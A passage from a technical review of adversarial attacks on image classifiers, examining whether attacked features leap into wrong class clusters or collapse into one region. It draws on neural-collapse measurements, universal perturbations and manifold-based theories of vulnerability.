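$$h = (r-s)\,w_y + s\,w_k.$$

The prediction changes at s = r/2, halfway along. There the length of h is

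$$\frac r2\,\|w_y+w_k\| = r\sqrt{\frac{1-\frac1{C-1}}{2}},$$

which is 0.67r for ten classes and 0.5r for three. At s = r the feature vector lands exactly on the rival's mean, and beyond that it overshoots.

Now suppose the attack sends equal shares of each class to all the rivals. The average attacked feature of class y is then $\left(r - \frac{C}{C-1}s\right)w_y$. For ten classes:

| s | Length of each attacked feature | Prediction | Average for class y |
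|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00r | y | $1.00\,r\,w_y$ |
| 0.5r | 0.67r | tie between y and k | $0.44\,r\,w_y$ |
| 0.9r | 0.89r | k | 0 |
| r | 1.00r | k | $-0.11\,r\,w_y$ |
| 1.5r | 1.63r | k | $-0.67\,r\,w_y$ |

An attack that stops as soon as the label flips moves every feature vector about a third closer to the centre. A researcher who measured only the overall spread would see this contraction and might mistake it for collapse into a shared region. A stronger attack on the same network keeps the original spread but moves the features into the wrong clusters, the pattern Su and colleagues measured. An even stronger attack spreads the features more widely than the clean ones.

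The row for s = 0.9r is the most misleading. All ten class averages coincide at the global mean, as if the classes had merged completely, but each feature vector is still 0.89r from that mean and most of the way to a wrong cluster.

The earlier formulas help to predict how large s will be. If the network prefers y to k by a margin M on the clean image, then at position s it prefers k by $M(2s/r-1)$. A targeted attack that stalls at a margin of 10 therefore stops at

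$$s = \frac r2\left(1+\frac{10}{M}\right).$$

With M = 10, the targeted attack stops at the target's mean. With M = 20 it stops short of the mean, at 0.75r, and with M = 5 it overshoots to 1.5r. A non-targeted attack has no such stopping point and should overshoot if the budget allows. Both predictions assume that features move in a straight line, which the Jacobian does not guarantee.

### One perturbation for every image

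A universal perturbation is a single pattern added to every image. Suppose it moves every feature vector by the same vector v, which is roughly what happens if J differs little between images. Take ten class means of length 1 in a simplex, with cosines of −0.11, and let v have length 3 and be perpendicular to all of them. Each shifted mean has squared length 1 + 9 = 10, and the inner product of any two is −1/9 + 9. Their cosine is therefore

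$$\frac{9-\frac19}{10} \approx 0.89.$$

Every difference between two feature vectors is the same as before, so the clusters are just as tight and just as far apart. The predictions haven't changed either, because v is perpendicular to every weight vector. But the feature vectors now lie in a narrow cone, so the ten well-separated classes appear to have collapsed if we measure only the angles.

The shift v needs a component along the weights to fool this network. Adding $a\,w_t$ to every feature vector makes the network predict t for all ten class means once a exceeds 1. All ten clusters then lie intact inside one decision region, but that region is not narrow and the classes in it do not mix.

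Subtracting the overall mean of the attacked features before measuring angles removes such a shift. Studies of neural collapse routinely centre class means this way, as *Guiding Neural Collapse* (2024) does in its definitions. Centring matters for work such as *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022), which builds universal perturbations by lowering the cosine between clean and attacked features.

The gradient formula also predicts where a universal attack will send features. A non-targeted universal perturbation follows the average of the gradients from all the images. With balanced classes in a simplex, the terms $-w_y$ cancel, which leaves $\sum_j \bar p_j w_j$, where $\bar p_j$ is the average probability that the network gives to class j over all images. If one class has a slightly higher average probability than the others, the next step raises it further. So even a non-targeted universal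 attack should drift towards a single label. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) reports that such attacks do generally push most images towards one common class.

### A test in networks simple enough to solve

These predictions are hard to check mainly because of the Jacobian, so a network in which J is known and constant makes a good test. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained such networks in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The directions for different concepts therefore can't all be perpendicular, and moving along one also changes the readings of others, which the paper calls interference.

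In their toy task, each input value counts as evidence for one of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. The network has two linear layers, $h = W_e x$ and $z = W_d h$, and h has only m dimensions, fewer than the number of classes. The Jacobian of h is just $W_e$. For a perturbation of limited Euclidean length, the best way to raise the score of class b relative to class a is therefore

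$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_b - w_a).$$

Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the perturbations that PGD found. The average cosine was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. Random directions scored 0.00.

Some agreement was inevitable, because in a linear network PGD follows $W_e^\top\sum_j p_j(w_j-w_y)$, a weighted mixture of the directions in the formula. But one rival class strongly dominates the mixture even when there are 89 rivals, which was not inevitable. This supports the prediction that a non-targeted attack moves features toward a single class.

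Researchers who replicated the toy experiments in 2026 kept running PGD after the label first changed, and the cosine rose to 1.00 in all three settings. As a tougher comparison, they also tested random directions that happened to fool the network. These had a cosine of 0.64 with the formula in the smallest network and 0.21 in the largest, so part of the original agreement comes from selecting perturbations that succeed.

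Robustness in the toy networks depended heavily on crowding. With m = 2, Stevinson and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. In the replication, where the networks trained for four times as long, it fell slightly less, from 100% to 18.7%. When every class had its own dimension, targeted attacks in the replication still followed the predicted direction exactly but failed to cross the boundary, so the formula predicts an attack's direction but not whether it succeeds.

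The toy networks also help explain why an attack made on one network can fool another. Rotating the feature space and the weights together doesn't change the best perturbation, so two networks whose class arrangements differ only by a rotation are vulnerable to the same attacks. Networks trained on independent inputs learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Transfer rose to 98% when classes tended to be active together in a fixed circular order and the arrangements nearly matched.

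### The same test on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer of m dimensions just before the class scores. For an attack from class a to class b, the last layer's weights predict a side effect on every other class c, proportional to $w_c\cdot(w_b-w_a)$. They compared this prediction with the actual perturbation's effect on each score, calculated from the pixel gradients, and left out a and b because they would agree automatically. The correlation fell from 0.89 with m = 2 to 0.16 with m = 10 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.61 with m = 20 to 0.34 with m = 100 on CIFAR-100.

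The simplex example explains the drop on CIFAR-10. In a simplex, $w_c$ has the same cosine with $w_b$ as with $w_a$, so the predicted side effect on every other class is zero. Ten classes need nine dimensions to form a simplex, and at m = 10 the average absolute cosine between the weight vectors was 0.12, close to the simplex value of 0.11. The predicted side effects were therefore very small, and most of the remaining side effects presumably came from the Jacobian.

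Widening the last layer made the networks only slightly more robust. Under a small budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was 11.5% with m = 2 and 13.8% with m = 10, although clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. The figures also count against the claim that interference in the last layer is the main cause of vulnerability. If it were, spreading the class directions almost as evenly as possible should have made the wider networks much more robust. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

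### How much a chosen target costs

In a perfect simplex, every other class is equally far away, so reaching any target class takes no larger change in feature space than reaching the easiest one. If this is roughly true of real networks, an attacker can send features to almost any cluster, and where they end up depends more on the attacker's choice than on a weak spot in the network. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) studied the extra distortion needed to reach a chosen target, measuring distortion as the mean squared change per input value.

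Their theorem concerns images as points in a cube with n dimensions. In such a cube, nearly all the volume lies close to any region that fills at least half of it. A target class may fill much less, say a fraction $V_0$, but widening its region by a distance of about

$$\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

is enough to bring it up to half. This extra distance doesn't depend on n, whereas a fixed distortion γ per input value corresponds to a total distance of $\sqrt{n\gamma}$, which grows with n. The relative cost of choosing the target therefore vanishes as images get larger. With $V_0$ = 0.1 and γ = 0.0001, the bound allows about 3.1 times the non-targeted distortion for colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, and about 1.3 times for 400 by 400.

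The theorem assumes that each class's images are spread fairly evenly through the cube, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues show that real images are not. They estimated that a class fills a volume of about $e^{-\lambda n}$, with λ between roughly 0.7 and 3. The guarantee is informative only if πγ exceeds λ, but for realistic distortions πγ is at most about 0.0003. The theorem also assumes that every class keeps a fixed share of the cube. The paper calls this reasonable for an accurate classifier, but almost every point in the cube is an image of static, and accuracy on photographs is little evidence of how a network labels static.

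The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to trace to one of ten generators. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes, ran PGD until it first succeeded, and recorded the distortion needed to fool the network on 90% of images. For the most robust network in each case, the table gives the ratio of targeted to non-targeted distortion, averaged over targets, with the ratio for the hardest target in brackets.

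| Pictures | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 3.82 (6.25) | 3.32 (4.50) | 2.17 (2.97) | 2.25 (3.15) |
| Food | 3.56 (5.46) | 3.17 (5.00) | 2.92 (4.15) | 2.63 (4.41) |
| AI-generated | 3.46 (6.46) | 2.27 (3.41) | 2.52 (3.71) | 3.90 (6.48) |

These ratios compare squared distances, so the perturbation needed to reach a chosen target is about 1.5 to 2 times as long on average and about 2.5 times as long in the worst case. Targeted attacks were feasible in practice for every pair of classes.

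The predicted decline with image size is less clear. The ratio falls for food, and for seeds up to 256 by 256, but it ends higher than it began for the AI-generated pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical noise in very small perturbations. The most robust network also differs between some of the sizes, so the columns don't isolate the effect of size. The absolute gap between the two distortions shrinks in every dataset, but so does the non-targeted distortion, by a factor of about 6 to more than 20.

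The ratios also show how far real networks are from the simplex example, where the ratios would be close to 1. Some rival classes are easier to reach than others, either because the class means are unevenly spaced or because the Jacobian moves features more readily in some directions. A non-targeted attack can exploit this unevenness, so the resulting wrong predictions may concentrate on a few labels.

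## Measured positions of attacked features in standard networks

The attack's objective pushes each feature vector towards a wrong class mean, but a real network can change the direction of that push, so the final positions of attacked features have to be measured. Su and colleagues measured them in ordinary networks that had reached neural collapse, where tight clean clusters make displacement easy to detect, and found that attacked features move towards wrong class means. Two studies of universal perturbations report results closer to the hypothesis that attacked features share one region.

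### Attacks on networks that have reached neural collapse

Su and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network, VGG11 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in a hundred classes) and ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet). They trained the networks for 400 epochs, or passes through the training images, which was long enough for neural collapse to set in. They repeated each run three times.

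Throughout training, they attacked the training images with PGD against the network's current parameters. The ℓ∞ budget was again 8/255, and they used five steps instead of ten on the larger ImageNette images.

The control experiment added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to each input value. The attack can change each value by at most 8/255, so the noise is on average at least as long as the perturbation. If the clusters survive the noise but not the attack, the cause must be the perturbation's direction rather than its length.

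They tracked neural collapse with five measures, each of which is zero in a fully collapsed network. Here, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of feature vectors around their own class mean, and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around the global mean.

- **Spread within classes** is $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\Sigma_W)$, where † marks the pseudo-inverse. It compares the spread inside classes with the distances between class means.
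- **Evenness of angles** is the average, over all pairs of classes, of $|\cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G) + 1/(C-1)|$.
- **Equality of lengths** is the standard deviation of the lengths $\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|$.
- **Alignment with the last layer** scales each weight vector $w_c$ and each centred class mean to length 1, then takes the square root of the summed squared distances between them.
- **Agreement with the nearest-mean rule** is the share of inputs for which the nearest class mean and the network's prediction differ.

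Gaussian noise barely changed these measures from their values on clean images. When attacked images were grouped by their true labels, their features no longer formed tight clusters or a simplex. The disruption grew steadily as the attack budget rose from 2/255 to 4/255 and 8/255.

Cluster leaping could produce most of this result, which might look like collapse into a shared region. In the earlier example, where the attack splits each class equally among the other nine class means, the measure of spread within classes rises from 0 to 720, although every feature vector sits exactly on a clean class mean.

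In the same example, the measure of angle evenness would stay at zero, because the shrunken averages form a smaller simplex. But Su and colleagues found that the even angles disappeared too. If attacked features do leap between clusters, they must do so unevenly, with some wrong classes receiving far more images than others.

### The same features grouped by predicted label

Su and colleagues next grouped the attacked images by the wrong label the network gave them, and compared the average of each group with the clean class mean for that label. The groups contained very different numbers of images, and on CIFAR-100 some labels can have no images. The averages also differed in length, but their directions were close to those of the clean class means. For scale, Su and colleagues note that 0.2 radians is 11.4 degrees, while the class means are 96.4 degrees apart. The pattern was the same on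 CIFAR-100.

They point out that this cluster leaping wasn't guaranteed, since a non-targeted attack only needs to move a feature vector away from its own class. The result agrees with the gradient derivation, in which the leading rival class soon has the most influence on the direction of movement.

These angles are between averages, which can line up with the class means even when individual feature vectors do not. Suppose attacked features pointed in completely random directions within the nine-dimensional space that ten class means span. If we grouped them by predicted label, each group's average would, by symmetry, point exactly at that label's class mean, but a typical member of the group would still be about 56 degrees away from it.

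If all classes shared one narrow region, most of the group averages would point in the wrong direction, so the small angles are good evidence against such a region. The exception is a region around the global mean, where the averages could keep their directions but would all be short. Su and colleagues instead describe a looser structure around the original simplex. We can't tell from the small angles whether attacked features leap into the wrong clusters or scatter across the wrong class regions.

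To make the groups equal in size, they also ran targeted attacks in a cycle, aiming each class at the next and the last at the first. Every attack succeeded, so every label received the same number of images, and grouping by true label gave the same ten groups as grouping by predicted label.

When the attacked features were grouped by target class, the group averages were again evenly spaced in angle and aligned with the last-layer weights of the target classes. On CIFAR-10, the lengths of the averages stayed unequal, and the spread within groups did not shrink to zero. The paper's introduction says the perturbed points end up "almost exactly" at the target's class mean. This fits the directions of the averages but overstates how tightly the individual feature vectors cluster.

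All these measurements use training images. The clusters that attacked test images enter are looser to begin with.

### Neighbours of individual attacked images

The positions of individual attacked images help distinguish leaping from scattering. In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) studied these positions in three small networks, two trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. They took attacked images of one class that the network assigned to another, such as 4s classified as 9s. In each hidden layer, they found each image's nearest neighbours among the training images of those two classes and counted how many came from the true class.

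The positions of attacked features depended on the attack. Under PGD, their neighbours switched from the true class to the wrong one. In the CIFAR-10 network and the fully connected MNIST network, almost all the neighbours came from the wrong class after several layers. In the convolutional MNIST network, the switch happened only at the end of the network.

By contrast, images from attacks that minimise the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of the perturbation often had more neighbours from the true class than from the wrong one, even near the last hidden layer. The network still misclassified these images. With an attack that changes as few pixels as possible, a slight majority of neighbours came from the wrong class.

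This is expected from the stopping rule, since minimal attacks stop near the decision boundary and PGD keeps going. On CIFAR-10, Pócoš and colleagues measured an average Euclidean length of 1.46 for PGD perturbations and 0.21 for ℓ2 attack perturbations. "Cluster leaping" therefore describes strong attacks on single images fairly well, but minimal attacks leave features in the gap between two clusters.

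Because the neighbour counts consider only two classes, they can't distinguish a feature vector that lies among the 9s from one that has scattered to a remote part of the 9s' region. Both would have more neighbours among the 9s than among the 4s. Pócoš and colleagues addressed this with the soft nearest neighbour loss, which compares the distances within each of two groups with the distances across all the points and is high when the groups intermingle. On MNIST, attacked features did intermingle with those of clean test images.

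The same paper includes "rubbish" images, patterns of noise that the network assigns to a class with at least 95% confidence. Their features stayed almost completely separate from those of the test images, so an image can receive a confident label even when its features lie outside that class's cluster. The mixing of attacked and clean features is therefore evidence that attacked features leap into another class's cluster rather than scatter. This evidence is weakest for PGD, whose features separated from the clean ones earlier in the network than those of the other attacks did.

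Where an attacked image ends up also seems to depend on where it started. For PGD on MNIST, clean images were on average already closer to the class the attack would move them to than to the remaining classes. The attack apparently moves most images to a nearby wrong class, which would help explain the uneven groups in the larger networks.

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports that, for ordinary images, a vote among an image's nearest neighbours in feature space largely agrees with the last layer's prediction. This agreement is higher in standard networks than in adversarially trained ones.

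### Earlier layers keep much of the original clustering

The displacement builds up as the image passes through the network. Su and colleagues computed class means after each block of layers, with five blocks in ResNet18 and eight in VGG11. In the early blocks, attacked features clustered by true class as much as clean ones did. Choosing the class with the nearest early-layer mean correctly classified about 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, for training and test images alike, although the same attacks can reduce the network's own accuracy to 0%.

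The clusters in these layers are loose even for clean images, since the spread within classes shrinks gradually from layer to layer. An accuracy of 40% is well above the 10% expected from guessing but far below the full network's accuracy on clean images. The early layers retain information about the true class but have not yet separated the classes well.

In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained slightly higher figures. They attacked CIFAR-10 test images with an automatic version of PGD, again with a budget of 8/255, which lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-20 and a ResNet-18 to 4.9%. Their defence compares an image's features with the class means in several layers and flags the image as attacked if they are too dissimilar. It then classifies flagged images by a vote across three middle layers, with each layer's vote going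 to the class whose mean is most similar to the image's features. This raised accuracy on attacked images to 44.17% for ResNet-20 and 46.1% for ResNet-18.

The defence lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.03% to 82.77% and from 92.24% to 80.01%. Sun, Wang and colleagues also chose the voting layers by their accuracy on attacked images, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. The ResNet-20 had unusually tight clusters in its last several layers and the ResNet-18 did not, yet the two did about equally well. Tight clustering in the late layers evidently doesn't explain why the middle layers preserve the true class.

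*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reports the same effect in other networks. When an attack makes a classifier label a dog as a car, predictions computed from its intermediate layers are still mostly "dog".

The attacks by Su and colleagues and by Sun, Wang and colleagues targeted the network's final output. An attacker who knew about the early-layer rule could attack the class means in those layers directly, so the 40% and 46% figures don't measure the rule's robust accuracy. They still help locate the damage. A perturbation can fool the last layer without disturbing the early clusters much, and the later layers turn a small displacement into a change of cluster.

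Universal perturbations follow a similar course. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tracked the entropy of each layer's activations in seven networks. They converted the activations into a probability distribution p with the softmax function and computed

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which is low when a few units dominate the layer. Each perturbation had one target label.

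Sun, Sun and Zhao found that attacked and clean images had similar entropy in shallow layers. In deep layers, attacked images had much lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation fed to the network alone. They conclude that the perturbation, rather than the image, dominates the deep layers. If so, attacked features of different classes should resemble one another, as they must if they collapse into one region. However, entropy is only one number per layer, and two feature vectors can have equal entropy while lying far apart.

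### A universal perturbation that squeezes features together

The clearest report of a shared region comes from medical imaging. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked encoders for microscope images of tissue. These encoders turn an image into a feature vector without assigning it a class, and most learn from millions of unlabelled images. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the clean features to distinguish nine tissue types, so the encoder's output serves as the penultimate layer.

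They then made a universal perturbation with a budget of 20 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, two and a half times the budget of Su and colleagues. They optimized it without labels to lower the cosine similarity between each image's attacked and clean features.

The perturbation, made using the encoder UNI2-h, reduced that encoder's accuracy on new images from 97.37% to 12.27%. Guessing among nine equally common classes would give 11.1%. The same perturbation also reduced accuracy for encoders not used to make it, from 96.42% to 48.69% for Prov-GigaPath and from 97.23% to 25.52% for Virchow2. Random noise within the same budget had almost no effect.

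An attack that successfully moves each single image out of its own class leaves an accuracy close to zero. We would expect an accuracy near 11%, which is about chance, if the classifier's output had stopped depending on the tissue type. The predicted probabilities fit this reading, since they spread over the wrong classes without a consistent peak. The other two encoders clearly retained more information about the classes.

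The maps also show the attacked features crowded together. In a PCA map, they form what Wang, Yang and colleagues call a "tight, squeezed cluster", while the clean features separate by tissue type. In a UMAP map, the clean features form clusters, while the attacked features form a largely undifferentiated mass. PCA preserves distances along the directions it shows, so its map is better evidence of crowding than the t-SNE maps in other studies.

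A uniform shift of all the features can't explain both maps, since it changes no distances. A shift followed by rescaling could explain the squeeze, and these encoders are transformers, whose normalisation steps bring vectors to a standard size. In the earlier example of ten class means of length 1 and a perpendicular shift of length 3, rescaling every shifted mean to length 1 reduces the distances between classes to about a third of their original size. The classes would be closer together but still distinct, so UMAP should still separate them. The reported mixing therefore suggests that some information about tissue type is lost.

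Wang, Yang and colleagues go further and conclude that the attack destroys the linear separability of the features. The drop in accuracy doesn't establish that, because their classifier was trained only on clean features and would also fail if intact clusters moved to a new place. A fairer test would be to train a new linear classifier on the attacked features. High accuracy on other attacked images would mean the classes were still separate, and accuracy still near 11% would mean they had merged.

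The journal version of the study, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), describes one exception to the general collapse. Images of smooth muscle resisted the attack better than images of the other eight tissue types in all the encoders tested. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tissue's uniform texture.

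### A universal perturbation that sends images to one label

Ye and colleagues used much the same objective on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 10/255. They call their perturbation "feature-gathering" because it draws features together.

The table gives the share of images whose prediction changed, the share of all attacked images that received the most common label, and the share that received one of the five most common labels. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a single label normally accounts for 0.1% of the images. The three DeiT networks are transformers and the rest are convolutional.

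| Network | Prediction changed | Most common label | Five most common labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.8% | 35.2% | 60.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.5% | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| VGG16 | 98.5% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| VGG19 | 97.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| ResNet50 | 96.2% | 51.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet152 | 95.6% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.5% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| DeiT-S | 83.5% | 63.8% | 74.1% |
| DeiT-B | 85.6% | 79.3% | 81.1% |

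In every network, the most common label was also the one the network gave to the perturbation alone. This agrees with the entropy measurements, in which the deep layers respond mainly to the perturbation. The label was brain coral for GoogLeNet, VGG16 and VGG19.

An attacker can move most images to almost any chosen class. Ye and colleagues also made targeted versions for VGG16, aimed at ten randomly chosen classes, and between 72.7% and 83.7% of the images received the intended label. The share rose to 93.7% when the target was brain coral, so images are easier to move to that class in this network.

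Attacked inputs classified as brain coral may not share one narrow region, since many intact clusters could lie inside that class's decision region. Ye and colleagues tried to determine whether the features had collapsed by grouping them by predicted label and measuring the spread within classes, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger})$. This measure fell after the attack. They conclude that the perturbation gathers features in a new direction and makes the collapse more severe, and that the variation between classes collapses too.

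The fall in this measure does not support the last part of that conclusion, because a lower value means each group is tighter relative to the distances between groups, as in neural collapse. If the groups had only moved closer together, the value would have risen.

The uneven group sizes can also distort the measure. VGG16 puts 93.3% of the 50,000 images in one group, which leaves about 3,300 for the other 999 labels, or about three per label. An average over three images lands some distance from its neighbours by chance, and the measure counts this as distance between classes. The measure can therefore fall even if no real clusters have formed. Grouping the images by true label would show whether the original classes mix, a part of the hypothesis that predicted labels can't test.

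The two universal perturbations also affect predictions differently, despite their similar objectives. The ImageNet networks assigned most images to one label, while the pathology encoder's probabilities spread over many labels. This may be because of how the networks were trained. The ImageNet networks were trained to separate the classes that Ye and colleagues counted. The pathology encoder was trained without the nine tissue labels, so there is no particular reason for its attacked features to gather deep inside one tissue type's region.

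### Whether the attack or the network decides

The kind of attack seems to matter more than the architecture. VGG and ResNet networks show cluster leaping when each image gets its own perturbation, and their predictions concentrate on a few labels when all images share one perturbation. Both convolutional networks and transformers show this concentration. For attacks on single images, the stopping rule alone determines whether features reach the wrong cluster or stay near the boundary.

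However, differences between the studies complicate comparison. Su and colleagues used small networks, mostly ten classes and a budget of 8/255, while the feature-gathering study used large networks, a thousand classes and 10/255. The pathology study changed the training method and raised the budget to 20/255.

The universal attacks also differ from the others in using one pattern for all images and an objective that ignores labels, and either difference could explain why the features gather. The shared pattern could be enough, since the gradient derivation predicts a drift towards one label even for an objective based on cross-entropy. The label-free objective could equally be responsible, since nothing in it draws a feature vector towards the cluster of any particular class.

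Wang, Yang and colleagues came closest to separating these influences. They attacked UNI2-h and its linear classifier in three ways, starting from a clean accuracy of 97.37%. Accuracy on the attacked images used to make the perturbation differed sharply from accuracy on new images.

| Perturbation | Objective | Accuracy on the images used to make it | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per image | Raise the loss on the correct label | 0.00% | 95.00% |
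| One per tissue type | Raise the loss on the correct label | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| One for all images | Lower the similarity to the clean features | 14.10% | 12.27% |

Accuracy in the third column is near zero for the attacks that use labels and near chance for the one that doesn't, which matches the expected difference between leaping and collapse. But accuracy measures position only indirectly, and the maps cover only the last row. The journal version adds a universal perturbation made with cross-entropy, which was less effective than the label-free one and transferred less well to other encoders. For this attack too, the journal version reports accuracy rather than feature positions.

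The missing experiment would attack one network with both objectives under the same perturbation budget, using a separate perturbation for each image and then a single perturbation for all images. It would also include targeted attacks, with one common target and with varying targets. For each attack, it would measure the overall spread of the features and the distances within and between classes, for both true and predicted classes, before and after subtracting the mean of the attacked features.

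If attacked features crowded together only when all images shared the same perturbation, whichever objective produced it, the shared pattern would be the cause. If label-free perturbations made separately for each image also moved the features into one region, the cause would be the objective. If the region appeared under every attack, including those with varied targets, it would be a property of the network, as the original hypothesis requires.

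## Theories that place the cause in the data manifold

Measurements show where attacked features end up, but not why a change of 8/255 per pixel is enough to move them there. Several theories attribute this to the shape of the set of natural images in input space. They build on the fact that images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) estimates that MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, lie near a set of 13 to 38 dimensions, depending on the method. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input values, the estimates range from 9 to 32.

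### Codimension

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell develop the simplest of these theories in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. They assume that the images of each class lie on a manifold of dimension k in a pixel space of dimension d, and that training rewards correct answers only on these manifolds. An attacker can move any point on a manifold by up to ε in any direction, so a robust classifier must be correct throughout a d-dimensional tube of radius ε around the manifold. The codimension, d − k, is the number of directions about which the data give no information.

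A small example shows how a boundary can be right on the manifold and wrong beside it. Suppose the first coordinate is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and every other coordinate is zero in all images. A linear classifier with weight 1 on the first coordinate and ±0.1 on each of the others makes no mistakes on this data. Gradient descent never corrects the other weights, because a weight on an input that is always zero has a gradient of zero. The distance from an image to the boundary is

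$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.01\,(d-1)}},$$

which is 0.96 in 10 dimensions but only 0.18 in 3,072. The best boundary would keep a distance of 1 in both.

The harmful weights in this example are left over from initialisation. Haldar and colleagues argue that these weights stop mattering if training converges, and that vulnerability comes mainly from a small random offset that each cluster of images has in all pixel directions, which the network learns to use. They prove that, for two-layer networks, the perturbation needed to fool the network shrinks as the gap between the two dimensions grows.

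Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the role of codimension by placing two concentric circles in spaces of increasing dimension. Ordinary networks became steadily less robust as the dimension grew. The attacks also pointed away from the circles, but so do random directions when the codimension is high. The table compares the share of one-step attacks within 10 degrees of perpendicular with the share expected from random directions, which is derived from the geometry of the sphere.

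| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In low codimension, the attacks are clearly closer to perpendicular to the data manifold than chance. At codimension 500 they are slightly less perpendicular than chance, so the angle does little to explain why they work.

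Their result on adversarial training concerns the balls of radius ε around the training images, which is where that method looks for attacks. For n training points on a manifold M, these balls fill a share of the tube of at most about

$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\right)^{k/2}\frac{\varepsilon^k\, n}{\mathrm{vol}(M)}.$$

The share of the tube that the balls fill goes to zero as the codimension grows, even if the balls cover the whole manifold. In high codimension, nearly all of the tube's volume lies near its outer edge, and a ball reaches that edge only directly above its centre. One of their experimental datasets has 225 training points on each of two flat squares with sides of length 20. With ε = 1, the balls cover both squares, but in 502 dimensions they fill at most 0.7% of the tube.

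A nearest-neighbour classifier avoids this problem because it gives a point off the manifold the label of the closest training point, however far from the manifold the point lies. For flat k-dimensional manifolds, a method that guarantees correct answers only inside the balls needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many training points to be equally robust, which is over 33 million times as many when k = 50.

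The theorem describes a worse case than real networks present, because it allows any answer outside the balls, while a real network interpolates between training points. Still, networks adversarially trained on the two squares remained vulnerable to perturbations smaller than the maximum size used in training, and they became more vulnerable as codimension rose. Even with 6,498 training points, they were less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450.

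### The dimpled manifold

Codimension makes a bad boundary possible but doesn't explain why training would produce one. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a mechanism for two-class networks. Early in training, in a phase the paper calls clinging, the decision boundary moves until it almost coincides with the image manifold. The boundary then slowly develops shallow bulges, or dimples, that pass just below the images of one class and just above those of the other.

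They reason that training moves the boundary towards each misclassified image, while images already on the correct side have little effect. The boundary therefore approaches the manifold from wherever it started. A network can still be confident about images next to its boundary if its score changes steeply in the perpendicular direction. If an image has score m and the score has slope s, the image lies about m/s from the boundary. For example, a score of 10 and a slope of 100 give a distance of 0.1.

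On this account, an adversarial perturbation is short because the dimples are shallow, and it looks like noise because it runs perpendicular to the directions in which natural images differ. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, which forces the decision boundary to bend more sharply between neighbouring images of different classes and may reduce accuracy on clean images.

Shamir and colleagues could observe both phases directly only in two and three dimensions. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the decision boundary. The distance fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated, which fits the theory. But it was small from the start, because even a random boundary passes close to most points in so many dimensions.

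They also estimated the image manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and split PGD perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was almost enough by itself to change the prediction. The part along the manifold looked sensible, for example opening the loops of an 8 to make a 2, but barely affected the scores. Autoencoders typically keep between a tenth and a hundredth of the dimensions, so 90 to 99% of the directions available to the attacker are perpendicular to the manifold. We would expect the same result from this high codimension alone, and the evidence for clinging and dimpling themselves comes mainly from the toy problems.

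### Inseparable classes and slow convergence

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which reducing the dimension of the data with PCA failed to make networks robust, which suggests that unused dimensions are not the whole cause of adversarial vulnerability. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, their paper, offers a theory to explain why. As before, "on-manifold" refers to high-variance directions in the data and "off-manifold" to low-variance ones.

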